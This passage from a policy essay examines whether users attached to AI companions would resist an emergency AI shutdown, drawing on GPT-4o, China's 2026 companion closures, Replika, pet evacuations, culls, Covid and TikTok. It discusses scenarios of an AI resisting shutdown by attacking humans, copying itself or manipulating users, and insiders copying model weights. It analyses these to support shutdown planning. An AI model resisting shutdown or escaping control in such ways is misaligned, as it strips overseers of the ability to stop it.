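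| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better in both cases, and humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein think a right against needless shutdown would be an unreliable way to prevent conflict between AI and humans. Suppose that this right, along with others against the worst treatment, guaranteed the AI an outcome worth 1,500 when it obeyed humans who were exploiting its work, and left the humans with 3,500. There would be an uneasy peace, because the AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and the humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone for 3,000.

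Now suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AI obedient, humans would have to give it more than 1,000 of that, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. No version of the right would then keep the peace. The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because humans could gain by breaking it later.

Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might give humans a cure for a disease in return for computing power. Both sides gain from such a trade and can expect to gain from the next one, so either would lose all future trade by destroying the other. *The pragmatic case for granting AIs legal rights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that relying on control alone may be unstable. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade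 would not restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humans with almost no loss to itself.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all AI rights would make a shutdown more dangerous, but it works poorly against Bengio and Elmoznino, who worry about a right to survive, because Salib and Goldstein also doubt that this right would keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein also want humans to keep some means of shutting systems down. They think even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help, because it would make an attack riskier for the AI.

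Their model is also of little use for understanding attached users, because it treats humans as a single player. It can't represent a user who sides with a chatbot against the company that runs it. Contract rights might give the AI less reason to resist a shutdown, but they might also increase the number of people who object to one, because more people would depend on the AI for practical reasons. Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of agreements between humans and AIs, and everyone with an unfinished agreement would lose something when the AI stopped.

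### Would an abrupt shutdown provoke more resistance?

According to the reactance argument, an emergency shutdown should provoke more resistance than the retirement of GPT-4o did. The argument's first premise is that people resist when somebody openly takes away a freedom, and resist harder when the coercion is more obvious. The second is that an emergency shutdown is more coercive than any product retirement, since users would get no notice and no say, and might face a government order. The argument does not depend on anyone believing that a chatbot is conscious, or even being very attached to it.

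Some evidence supports the first premise. Lai cites earlier experiments suggesting that people often resist a constraint more strongly when it comes as an overt, coercive threat than when it arises passively. The 31 most coercively worded #Keep4o posts fit this, though they are a very small sample. Another 41 posts said outright that OpenAI had removed a choice but did not use words like "forced". Rights-based protest was no more common in these than in posts that said little or nothing about choice. If the pattern is real, feeling forced mattered more to this kind of protest than losing the option did.

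Lai also draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving a service) and voice (trying to change it from within). Research on other online platforms suggests that users protest more when leaving is hard and they have no effective way to be heard. An emergency shutdown would leave users no time to be heard, and those who think their companion exists only in one model would not see another model as a replacement.

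But people may accept a restriction if they believe the reason for it. A driver who is furious about a road closed for a film shoot would usually take the same detour without complaint if the bridge ahead had collapsed. We don't know how angry the #Keep4o users would still have been if they had believed that the model was helping someone attack a power station.

Neither Lai nor Naito tested this, but an experiment could. Researchers could ask users of a companion app what they would do if it were closing tonight, telling half of them that the company is saving money and the other half that the model is dangerous. Their answers would be an imperfect guide to behaviour, but they would separate the effect of an abrupt shutdown from the effect of the reason for it, which the GPT-4o case cannot do.

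Reactance could also begin long before any emergency. A law that lets officials switch off chatbots threatens users' freedom from the day somebody proposes it, and opponents could spend months campaigning against it.

A company could give users back a little of the lost choice afterwards. Lai suggests that companies provide archives, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model. After an emergency shutdown, users could still receive their old conversations and the written description of their companion's personality, since neither requires running the dangerous model. That might be enough for people who think their companion can continue on another model, but it would do little for the user who said that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o.

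### When would fear and authority prevail?

Salib and Goldstein take the opposite view of how the public would behave. They write in passing that if an AI resisted shutdown by harming someone, copying itself elsewhere or manipulating users, a broad swath of people, including officials, "would almost certainly intervene on the AI company's side". They cite no evidence about public reactions, and their example is an easy one because everyone can see that a system openly fighting its owners is dangerous. If only the company's monitors caught a system doing something alarming, almost nobody else would have seen the danger.

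The fuller argument has to be reconstructed, and it seems to depend on these conditions:

1. Users believe that the system is dangerous.
2. They trust whoever tells them so.
3. The people who carry out the order are not attached to the system, or do their job anyway.

The first two are closely linked, because most users would have to rely on a warning. #Keep4o campaigners did not believe OpenAI when it talked about safety, but they might believe a hospital that had lost its records, or researchers with nothing to gain. If a company has used safety to justify many smaller, unpopular changes, its most attached users may no longer believe it when the danger is serious.

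Stopping the system, however, requires only the third condition. If the engineers follow the order, the model shuts down even if every user thinks the warning is a lie. Authority can work here without fear, and Salib and Goldstein explain why it usually does in their account of how law coordinates behaviour. Judges, police and soldiers enforce the law by default, and individuals who deviate face penalties and seldom change the outcome unless many others agree on what to do instead. An attached user who objects faces the same obstacles. Users' beliefs matter more afterwards, when there may be pressure to restart the system.

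The third condition concerns very few people, some of whom presumably talk to chatbots after work like everybody else. The OpenAI employee who hoped that GPT-4o would die soon clearly did not share the campaigners' feelings, but a colleague might. One attached engineer could do more to obstruct a shutdown than 20,000 petitioners, either by hesitating when nobody else is on duty or by copying the weights. A company can guard against hesitation by letting several people stop the system independently. To guard against copying, it has to limit how many people can access the weights, so the power to stop a model should not come with the ability to copy it.

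## What happened when new rules ended AI companions in China?

In July 2026, two of China's biggest chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, removed their AI companions as a new government rule took effect. Users grieved and complained much as GPT-4o's users had. But the state backed these removals, whereas OpenAI had decided on its own when to withdraw GPT-4o and when to bring it back.

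Doubao and Qwen are general-purpose assistants that also let people create characters with a chosen personality, voice and backstory. Chinese companies call these characters "agents", although many of them only talk. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes users who based their characters on celebrities, game characters, former partners and dead relatives.

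### What the rules required

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator also signed them. The Measures cover AI services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service bots, office assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they also offer that kind of interaction.

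None of the rules' 32 articles orders companies to close companions for adults (full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa, 2026). The only outright ban on virtual partners and relatives, in Article 14, applies to services for minors. A company may still offer an adult a virtual boyfriend, but it must ask for the user's age and an emergency contact, remind the user of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. If a user clearly threatens suicide, the company must step in and alert the guardian or emergency contact.

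Any service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users also needs a safety assessment, which the company must send to the provincial internet regulator.

The government does not seem to have wanted to abolish companions. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for old people, and a 2025 State Council policy called for faster development of companion apps (Dong and Wang, 2026, *Targeted Regulation of Humanlike AI Interaction Services*).

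Article 8 is harder to comply with. It forbids companies from pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate interviewed by Sixth Tone, had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day. A company would probably struggle to prove that its product had not encouraged such heavy use. Dong and Wang think the Measures define their main concepts poorly. Lü (2026) reports in *Doubao and Qwen Close Agent Features Together, and Users Object to a Blanket Approach* that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards when the companies announced the closures.

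The fines are tiny for companies this large. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases and reach 200,000 yuan, or about $29,000, if someone's life or health is harmed. But regulators can also make a company suspend new registrations, and can order it to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could lose much more from either measure than from a fine.

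### When the companions disappeared

Tencent acted first, closing the agent feature in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, as Fu and Feng (2026) reported in *Several Platforms Announce the End of AI Chat Agents*. NetEase announced in June that it would shut its companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July, and called the closure a normal business adjustment.

| App | Notice | Closure | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
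| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Mid-June | 30 June | Tencent told users to save their chats first |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4 July | 10 July for humanlike and user-made agents, 15 July for the rest | No access after closure, then deletion |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | 15 July | Users could view and save it until 15 October |

Reports give different dates for Qwen's shutdown because Alibaba closed the feature in two steps. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) gives both dates, while accounts that mention only 15 July are giving the date the whole agent service ended. Someone with a companion on Qwen would have lost it on 10 July, six days after the announcement. Ifeng Tech's *Qwen No Longer Lets Users Create Agents* (2026) had already reported on 1 July that people could no longer create new agents and that the existing humanlike ones would be removed by the middle of the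 month.

Doubao's users had 12 days' notice, almost as long as the 15 days OpenAI gave before GPT-4o's final retirement. ByteDance pointed them to a substitute, its separate app for role-playing characters, Maoxiang, and let them transfer some material there. However, the companion's memory of past conversations did not transfer, according to Huxiu's *Your AI Partner Is About to Be Forced Offline* (2026). Users who wanted a complete copy of their chats had to save them piece by piece, and some had tens of thousands of messages.

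A graduate student called Xiaojing told Lengshan Record that she had talked to an AI character for 673 days (*My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer*, 2026). She couldn't transfer any of her chats because another user had created the character. She copied its personality into another app, but gave up because the replies there were incoherent.

Neither company told users that their companions were dangerous. Doubao's notice gave a "product function adjustment" as the reason, and IT Home's *Qwen's Humanlike and User-Made Agents Go Offline on 10 July* (2026) quotes Alibaba as citing upgrades and maintenance. Users had to work out the connection with the Measures or learn about it from the news.

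### Why did the companies go further than the rules?

The best evidence that the Measures still allowed companions for adults is that Maoxiang, Doubao's own substitute, went on offering humanlike characters after 15 July. *Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao Remove Agents as New Companion Rules Approach* (Yang and Li, 2026) also reports that another company in the business said it planned no major changes beyond closer compliance.

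A person who works on AI content safety told Yang and Li that the big companies had not finished the new safety assessments, so they closed the features in the meantime. Checking every agent would have been a huge job because users had made millions of them and, as Huxiu explains, a user could steer even an agent made for practical tasks into an emotional relationship. Lawyers told the *Economic Observer*, in an article Huxiu republished, that running ordinary tools and companions in one app under a single set of controls was risky, and that moving companions to a separate app was the safest arrangement.

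The companies probably had financial reasons too. Role-playing chats used a lot of computing power and earned little, according to the report that Ifeng Tech summarised. An industry observer cited both compliance and weak commercial prospects to the state-run *Global Times* (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

The closures are a poorer test of official authority than they first appear, because the Measures set the date and created the legal risk but the companies chose how to respond. They may have welcomed a reason to drop an expensive feature. Many of the Chinese users were getting their companions free, whereas OpenAI had paying subscribers to lose in August 2025.

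Some users told Lü that the apps could charge for companions, and that if the worry was about children, the companies could check identities instead of closing the feature to everyone. Both proposals were reasonable. Identity checks would have helped companies comply with the ban on virtual partners for minors, but they would have done nothing about an adult who talked to a companion for five hours a day.

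### How users responded

*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes many complaints. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and others started a social media campaign urging people to phone the authorities and the companies. Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days and told the Associated Press it felt as if their parents had separated them.

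Users had filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer websites by mid-August, according to Lengshan Record. They also posted daily updates on their efforts to defend their rights and left bad reviews for the substitute apps. One young man said he had ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung to be delivered to a platform founder's address.

A thousand complaints is a small number for apps this size. Huxiu put Doubao's monthly users at 345 million, so even if every complaint had been about Doubao, that would be about one per 345,000 users. But we can't tell what share of attached users complained, because most users may never have had a companion and the last published count of agents is from May 2024. That count was 8 million, when Doubao had only 26 million monthly users, and some people had made several agents.

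Several users talked about suing. Lengshan Record reported that some had begun legal action, but it named no court or case, and much of the lawsuit news that users pasted into comment sections was unverified. Users also passed on supposed inside information that the closure was temporary. Other users refused to move their data, and any Doubao users among them who saved no copy would be unable to recover it after 15 October.

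The protesters' public arguments are a bad guide to their motives. To win support from outsiders, many insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their agents and were defending their "digital intellectual property". They had good reason to deny dependence, because the Measures treat it as a harm and admitting to it would have supported the case for closure. Several people also told Lengshan Record that relatives or friends had scorned their relationships. When Lai read posts about GPT-4o, users expressed attachment more often than any other attitude. A similar count of Chinese posts might find mostly arguments about property rights, even if just as many of the writers were grieving.

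Some people grieved without protesting, so counting protesters would miss them. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, understood the anger but thought that nobody could fight a big technology company. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and barely noticed. Another woman had recreated her grandfather on one of the apps. On the day before he was due to disappear, she avoided talking to him and compared herself to someone looking away before an injection, as The Paper reported in *A Red Exclamation Mark After Texting "Grandpa"* (2026).

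Many people tried to rebuild their companions somewhere else. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, wrote a tool for exporting chats and released it for free three days before Doubao's deadline. More than 200 people saved his instructions, and dozens reported that their companions were running again. Users could do this because the companies had removed a feature but not the underlying models.

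Rebuilding a companion did not satisfy everyone. A user named Chen had modelled hers on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for a new version on another platform. She told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same and that she would happily pay if Doubao reopened the feature.

### Did the real motive have to do with births?

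Many Chinese people suspected that the government was trying to get women to have children. China's population is shrinking, and official policy encourages larger families. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu who was not especially attached to AI herself, told the Associated Press that virtual apps "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life" get banned.

The Measures do not mention births. They would also be a poor way to raise the birth rate, since they let adults keep virtual partners and also apply to companions for pensioners. The official explanations concern children, mental health and addiction, and the rules on suicide and minors fit those aims well. But the Measures refer to harm to "real relationships", which someone who distrusts the government could easily read as a hint about marriage.

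The suspicion matters even if it is wrong. Chinese authorities have spent years pressing women to have babies, so a woman told that her AI boyfriend is bad for her can easily suspect that the real aim is to raise the birth rate. The #Keep4o campaigners similarly believed that OpenAI's talk of safety concealed a business decision. In both cases, people rejected the stated danger by pointing to another motive for announcing it. People could respond the same way to an official warning about a dangerous AI system, particularly if the government or company giving it had something else to gain.

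Li, the postgraduate, was easier to persuade. She said she could understand the business and regulatory reasons and objected mainly to how bluntly the company had ended a relationship she valued.

### Authority without agreement

The companies closed the features on schedule, although many users remained attached and some did not believe the official reasons. They could do so because they did not need users' consent. Employees had to remove the features, and the companies had to satisfy regulators. By mid-August, the platforms had not replied publicly to the protests, according to Lengshan Record.

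Neither Doubao nor Qwen appears to have restored its companions by early December 2026. Under the terms of Doubao's notice, users have been unable to recover their old characters there since 15 October, so reopening the feature would not bring back a companion whose user had saved nothing. Yang (2026) reported in *Tencent Yuanqi Ends Service* that Tencent also closed Yuanqi, a platform for building and distributing agents, on 9 November. Yuanqi served businesses as well as individuals, so its closure may have been unrelated to companions.

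State authority does not fully explain why the companies held firm, since OpenAI also ignored a large protest in February 2026 without a government order. The Measures probably did add a common deadline. An angry ChatGPT subscriber could threaten to move to a competitor, but within about two weeks Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had all removed the same feature from their main apps. Users who uninstalled Doubao could not put pressure on ByteDance by taking their companions to Qwen. An order that applied to every developer of a dangerous kind of AI would weaken the threat to leave in the same way.

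Another reason for the calm is that openly opposing government policy is risky in China, and censors can remove posts that attract too much attention. Complaining to a consumer website about a company is much safer than organising against a regulator, so more people may have objected than protested. In a country with a freer press and independent courts, the same closures might have led to petitions, hearings and an injunction.

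There was also no emergency. The government published the rules three months before they took effect, and most users had at least several days to say goodbye, although some did not see the notice in time. For more urgent cases, Article 24 of the Measures requires a company that discovers a major safety risk to take steps such as limiting functions or stopping the service. Article 20 normally requires advance notice of a closure, but allows a prompt public announcement instead when advance notice is impossible. Doubao and Qwen gave notice and cited ordinary product changes, so we don't know how their users would have reacted to being told that their companions had been stopped overnight because they were dangerous.

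### Replika in 2023

Italy's action against Replika is a useful comparison because users did get something back. On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because the app had no real age check. The order did not cover users in other countries or tell Luka to keep the app running without erotic roleplay.

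Luka nevertheless removed erotic roleplay for users around the world that month. The Italian order did not require this, and it is unclear how far the order caused it. In late March, after weeks of protest, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that people who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version of their companion, though newer users could not.

| | What the regulator required | What the company chose | What users got back |
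|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | An end to processing Italian users' data | Removing erotic roleplay worldwide | The earlier version, for existing users only |
| Doubao and Qwen, 2026 | Safeguards for all users, and no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Closing the agent feature to everyone | Apparently nothing by early December |

Replika's users therefore won a concession from Luka on something it controlled. They did not overturn the Italian order, which remained in force until the authority suspended it, with conditions, that June. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for breaking data protection law.

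The same division might appear after an emergency shutdown. If officials ordered a company to stop one dangerous model, and the company also withdrew two similar ones as a precaution, attached users would have a better chance of getting those two back than the one officials had ordered stopped. Restoring them would be harmless if the precaution was unnecessary, but dangerous if all three models did share the same fault, as the company suspected.

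The Chinese companies could in principle have reopened companions to adults after finishing their safety assessments, but they had less reason to than Luka did. Replika's companions were Luka's main product, and many of the people who missed them were paying subscribers. Doubao would still have hundreds of millions of users even if everyone who had loved an agent left.

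## Do danger and official orders override attachment elsewhere?

Nobody has yet had to stop a widely loved AI system in an emergency. The closest evidence comes from official orders that threatened other things people loved, such as pets during evacuations, farm animals during epidemics, or visits to relatives during Covid-19. Another case is the US law against TikTok, which the government successfully defended in court and then declined to enforce.

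The pet cases differ from an AI shutdown because someone who flees a flood with a dog can obey the order and keep the dog, since the flood endangers them both. In an emergency shutdown, officials would be telling users that the thing they love is the danger, so users could not obey and keep it. A cull of infected animals is a closer comparison.

### Pets in floods and hurricanes

On 1 January 1997, officials advised residents of Yuba County, California, to leave because of flooding. A levee broke the next day, and the advice became an order. Six months later, Heath, Kass and colleagues surveyed 397 of the affected households by telephone (*Human and Pet-related Risk Factors for Household Evacuation Failure*, 2001). Among households with pets, 20.9% had stayed behind, compared with 16.3% of those without, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Children made a bigger difference, with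 the odds of staying 0.4 times as high in households with children as in those without (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.8). Among pet owners, the risk of staying rose with the number of animals.

Even if the gap was real, it was modest. Of all households, 19.4% stayed. If pet owners had left at the same rate as everyone else, 16.3% would have stayed, so pets would explain about a sixth of the failures to evacuate. Heath and Linnabary (2015), in *Challenges of Managing Animals in Disasters in the U.S.*, estimate a higher share, 20% to 30%, based on several evacuations. They also argue that pets are the most important factor emergency managers can still influence once a disaster is close.

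Heath and colleagues found that many of these owners stayed because of practical obstacles, such as having several animals, an outdoor dog or no cat carrier. Heath and Linnabary therefore suggest that officials going door to door hand out leashes and cardboard carriers. Owners who would leave if given a carrier were probably not defying the order to go.

The best-known statistic about pets and evacuation comes from a poll about Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and people often misquote it. The Fritz Institute (2006), which sponsored the poll, reported that 42% of 1,089 adults affected by the storm had stayed behind. About a third of that group (32%) said they had chosen to stay for reasons other than a lack of resources, and 44% of those who chose to stay cited pets. Michigan Public's *A lesson learned after pets were left behind in Hurricane Katrina* (2025) instead reports that nearly half of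 all those who didn't evacuate had stayed because of a pet.

That is roughly 14% of the people who stayed and 6% of everyone surveyed. People could give more than one reason, and 82% of those who chose to stay said they hadn't wanted to leave their homes. Many of the others had nowhere to go or no car.

People's predictions about themselves are more dramatic. In an American Kennel Club survey, 62% of 1,006 pet owners said they would defy the authorities in a disaster if they could not take their pets (dvm360, *AKC Survey says owners would defy evacuation to stay with pets*, 2006). Respondents risked nothing by saying so, and dog lovers answering a kennel club probably felt strongly. Their answers also assumed that they could not take their pets, a situation the authorities have since tried to make rare.

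The *Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of 2006*, which became law about 13 months after Katrina, requires state and local emergency plans to take account of people with pets. It also allows federal money to pay for shelters that accept animals. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* (Hunt, Bogue and Rohrbaugh, 2012) surveyed 117 people who lived in mandatory evacuation zones when Irene hit the East Coast in 2011. Of the 90 pet owners, 57% had left, compared with 63% of the 27 people without pets. The difference was not statistically significant.

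Hunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the law and the publicity around Katrina had helped. Their sample can't show that, because it was too small to rule out a gap of 20 percentage points and most participants had responded to advertisements or online posts. We also don't know how many of the owners who left would have stayed if they couldn't have brought their animals. Of the 39 owners who stayed, 20 said pet-related problems had strongly influenced them, but 26 said their main reason was to watch over their property, and 23 hadn't found the hurricane threatening.

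The law may have mattered less than the change in attitudes. Glassey (2018), in *Did Harvey Learn from Katrina?*, interviewed six people who had led the animal response to Hurricane Harvey in Texas in 2017. All six thought that evacuating pets with their owners had become normal. Most of those who knew the law, which was described as "no carrot and no stick", were disappointed by it.

*Pet Loss in an Urban Firestorm* reports that during Katrina, some New Orleans residents took their pets to the Superdome, the stadium used as a shelter, and then had to abandon them there because the transport out of the city did not accept animals. These owners were attached enough to bring their pets that far, but because officials controlled the only way out, they could separate people from their pets without persuading anyone that it was right.

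After an emergency shutdown, users still could not talk to the model even with a copy of their old conversations, so having the copy would not be equivalent to bringing the dog in an evacuation.

### The calf that lived and the ostriches that didn't

In 2001 Britain was trying to stop an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease by slaughtering livestock, including healthy animals on farms neighbouring infected ones, to create "firebreaks". Officials killed 15 cattle and 30 sheep at Clarence Farm in Devon for one of these firebreaks. The NZ Herald reported that they missed a white calf, born on 13 April, which lay beside her dead mother for five days until officials returned to disinfect the farm. The farmers, Philip and Michaela Board, named her Phoenix and called reporters.

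The Ministry of Agriculture insisted on killing the calf, Phoenix, and twice tried to enter the farm to do so, according to the BBC's *Phoenix is 'ray of light' for future* (2001). The Boards told officials to get an injunction, The Independent reported. Even the regional director of the National Farmers' Union, which had called for rapid and extensive slaughter, supported sparing her. By 26 April, the prime minister's office had announced a policy change that let Phoenix live. The reprieve came 48 hours after the ministry's refusal to spare her, according to spiked's *Phoenix* (2001).

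Whether the calf caused the change is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Cute Calf Helps Limit Livestock Slaughter* reported that she was credited with forcing it. The government denied this, according to the BBC's *Calf's plight 'did not change policy'* (2001), and Just Food reported its explanation that the epidemic was receding. New cases had indeed fallen. I think the outcry affected at least the timing, because only two days passed between "has to die" and the reprieve, and the epidemic cannot have changed much in that time.

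The concession applied only to cattle on neighbouring farms, which officials would now kill only if they tested positive, according to Dairy Industries International's *Healthy cattle saved by cull policy shift*. Officials would still kill every animal on an infected farm within 24 hours, and sheep and pigs on neighbouring farms within 48 hours, because those species were more likely to spread the disease. So the government gave way over healthy-looking cattle when the danger was falling, and kept the parts of the policy it thought mattered most.

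By the time Phoenix was rescued, Britain had slaughtered more than 2 million animals, most of which never had a name or a photograph in the newspapers. Anyone who looks only at famous rescues will overestimate how often rescues succeed.

The Canadian case lasted much longer and ended differently. On 31 December 2024, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered a cull at Universal Ostrich Farms in British Columbia after two dead birds tested positive for avian flu (Manitoba Co-operator, *B.C. ostriches now to be culled after ruling*, 2025). The owners fought the order, and supporters gathered at the farm.

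The Federal Court upheld the agency's decision in May 2025, and the Federal Court of Appeal did the same on 21 August. On 6 November, 310 days after the cull order and with about 330 birds still alive, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the owners' appeal. A temporary court order had kept the birds alive in the meantime, according to Cassels' *SCC Gives Green Light for Cull of Ostriches at BC Ostrich Farm* (2025). When the news reached the farm, supporters formed a prayer circle and one called the agency "criminals", CJME reported. Marksmen shot the ostriches that night.

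Protesters could not change the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's decision. Judges delayed its enforcement for most of a year, even though, as the agency pointed out, both lower courts had found that it acted reasonably and fairly. A legal challenge can therefore cause a long delay even if it loses every ruling on the substance of the case.

Users who went to court over an AI shutdown would have a weaker case for a similar delay. Judges had a good reason to pause the cull, because an appeal is pointless once the birds are dead. A company can restart a halted model if it keeps the weights, so a judge would have less reason to keep the model running during the case. The ostriches also stayed alive until the courts had finished, whereas a model stopped in an emergency would already be off, and under the *AI Kill Switch Act* it would stay off during a challenge. Attached users would probably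 have a much better case against deleting the weights, since deletion, like a cull, is irreversible.

### What makes people obey a warning?

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) pooled 49 studies of hurricane evacuation, 38 on real warnings and 11 on imaginary ones. Households were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, saw signs of the storm, saw other people leaving, or expected to suffer severe harm. Those in risky areas or mobile homes were also more likely to leave. Age, income and other personal characteristics mattered less.

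*Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021) pooled 36 studies and also found that people who perceived more risk were more likely to leave. It did not identify official orders as a factor, so the two reviews disagree somewhat about the effect of orders.

One explanation for weak effects is that many people do not know what officials have ordered. PreventionWeb described a survey conducted before and after a hurricane in which almost half of the evacuees lived outside the mandatory zones. Fewer than a third of the people inside those zones seemed to understand that they were under an order. Researchers who count everyone who stayed as disobedient will include many people who did not realize they had been ordered to leave.

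The timing of evacuation orders also matters. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) examined the Palisades and Eaton fires, which killed 29 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. The study divided the area into squares about 2.4 kilometres wide and compared the number of Facebook users in each square with the usual number. People closer to the fire left earlier. Where orders came late or at night, fewer people left, and those who did took longer to go. The data can't show whether people who stayed had refused to leave or were asleep.

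An AI company that discovers a problem can halt its system without consulting users first. But the hurricane research suggests that if it wants users to accept the halt afterward, it will have to show them the danger. Danger people can see, such as smoke, is more convincing than a blog post about server logs.

Someone fleeing a hurricane is also protecting themselves. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* found that the best predictors of whether people intended to leave in an imaginary storm were believing that leaving would reduce the harm and believing that they could get hurt at home. A chatbot user might not believe that a shutdown would reduce the harm or that they were in danger themselves. If the system had attacked a hospital in another country, the user would be giving up a companion to protect strangers. If rival companies were running similar models, the user could reasonably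 question whether stopping this one would help.

The evidence on false alarms is fairly reassuring. *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (Mensour, 2024) summarizes a review by Huang and colleagues, which found that people who had evacuated unnecessarily were no less likely to leave the next time. But when a hurricane misses a town, residents can usually see on television that the storm was real and hit somewhere else. If a company stopped a model over a suspected attack and then found nothing, it would have no such footage, and its users might conclude that there had never been any danger. I would therefore expect false alarms about AI to damage trust more than false alarms about storms do.

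Distrust is harder to study. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters* (Del Prete, Valente and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 98 studies and listed distrust of aid providers among the barriers to evacuation, but cited only one study for it.

Huang and colleagues also found that 10 of the 17 factors they examined had about as large an effect in imaginary hurricanes as in real ones. So asking companion users how they would react to an imaginary shutdown could be a reasonable way to learn which kinds of warning would work, even if their answers exaggerated how many people would protest.

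### Covid-19 and the limits of patience

Covid-19 restrictions are useful evidence because they lasted a long time and separated people from one another. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of fear from the effect of the law. They used phone-location data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring places with and without stay-at-home orders. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Most of those who stayed home did so because they were afraid of the virus, whatever the local rules were.

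Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, compared how European regions responded to the first lockdowns. People cut their non-essential trips more in regions where trust in politicians had been higher before the pandemic. This does not prove that trust was the cause, because high-trust regions differ from others in many ways.

Petherick and colleagues (2021) used surveys from 14 countries to test many commentators' prediction that people would quickly tire of pandemic rules. They found that it depended on how hard a rule was to follow. People kept their distance from others slightly less as the months passed, while mask-wearing increased. Wearing a mask soon becomes a habit, but going without company is hard every day, and losing a companion chatbot is closer to going without company.

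The rules on visiting hospitals and care homes tested attachment most severely. In 2020, many institutions barred families from seeing relatives, including some who were dying. These families were at least as attached to their relatives as anyone is to a chatbot, but the rules worked immediately because staff controlled the doors. Families later organised against the rules, and in November 2021 Texas voters amended the state constitution to guarantee people in care facilities an in-person visitor whom no future health order could exclude.

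An emergency shutdown could plausibly follow the same course. Shock and fear would be strongest on the first day, when the halt needs the least public support. Months later, some people would still miss the system, while everyone else would have stopped thinking about the danger. The people who missed it would be asking for its return and, like the Texan families, for a rule that limits the next shutdown.

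### TikTok: a legal order that nobody enforced

TikTok is a video app, not an AI companion. Its 170 million American users were attached to it in various ways, and some earned their living there. But it is the clearest recent case of a government trying to remove very popular software because of a danger its users could not see.

In April 2024, President Biden signed a law that gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Congress worried that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data through the app or manipulate what they watched. While the bill was in committee that March, TikTok urged users to phone their representatives, and congressional offices were overwhelmed with calls. The committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day.

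The law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 for each user they helped reach TikTok, but it did not require users to do anything. The Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent on 17 January 2025. TikTok stopped working in the United States on the night of 18 January, a few hours before the deadline.

TikTok was back the next day. Donald Trump, who was about to take office, had promised not to enforce the law straight away, and on 20 January he signed an order delaying enforcement for 75 days. He extended the delay repeatedly. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores in February after the Justice Department assured them that they would not be punished. In January 2026, just over a year after the deadline, a new American joint venture took over the US app, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%. Apart from the few hours it was offline, users had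 the app throughout.

The law had support from both parties, the highest court had approved it, and enforcement depended on a handful of companies that had already complied. These are the usual reasons to expect an official order to succeed. The order failed because the person responsible for enforcing it decided not to. Attachment had not defeated it at any of the earlier points.

TikTok's popularity only partly explains why its users got their way. Trump had said that he had "a warm spot" for the app, which he credited with helping him among young voters, so its popularity clearly mattered to him. But he was also negotiating with China over trade, and some wealthy investors in ByteDance were influential Republicans. Public support for a ban had also been falling, from 50% in March 2023 to about a third in early 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Users had been unable to stop a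 united Congress, but the app's popularity helped them once a powerful politician had his own reasons to take their side.

The lack of visible harm made restoring TikTok easier to defend. Officials had warned about what China might do, but much of the evidence was secret, and nothing bad seemed to happen when the app came back on 19 January. Restoring it would have been much harder to defend if someone had used it the previous week to shut down an electricity grid.

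### Which case would a shutdown resemble?

| Case | Could people see the danger? | Who had to act? | Was there a substitute? | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
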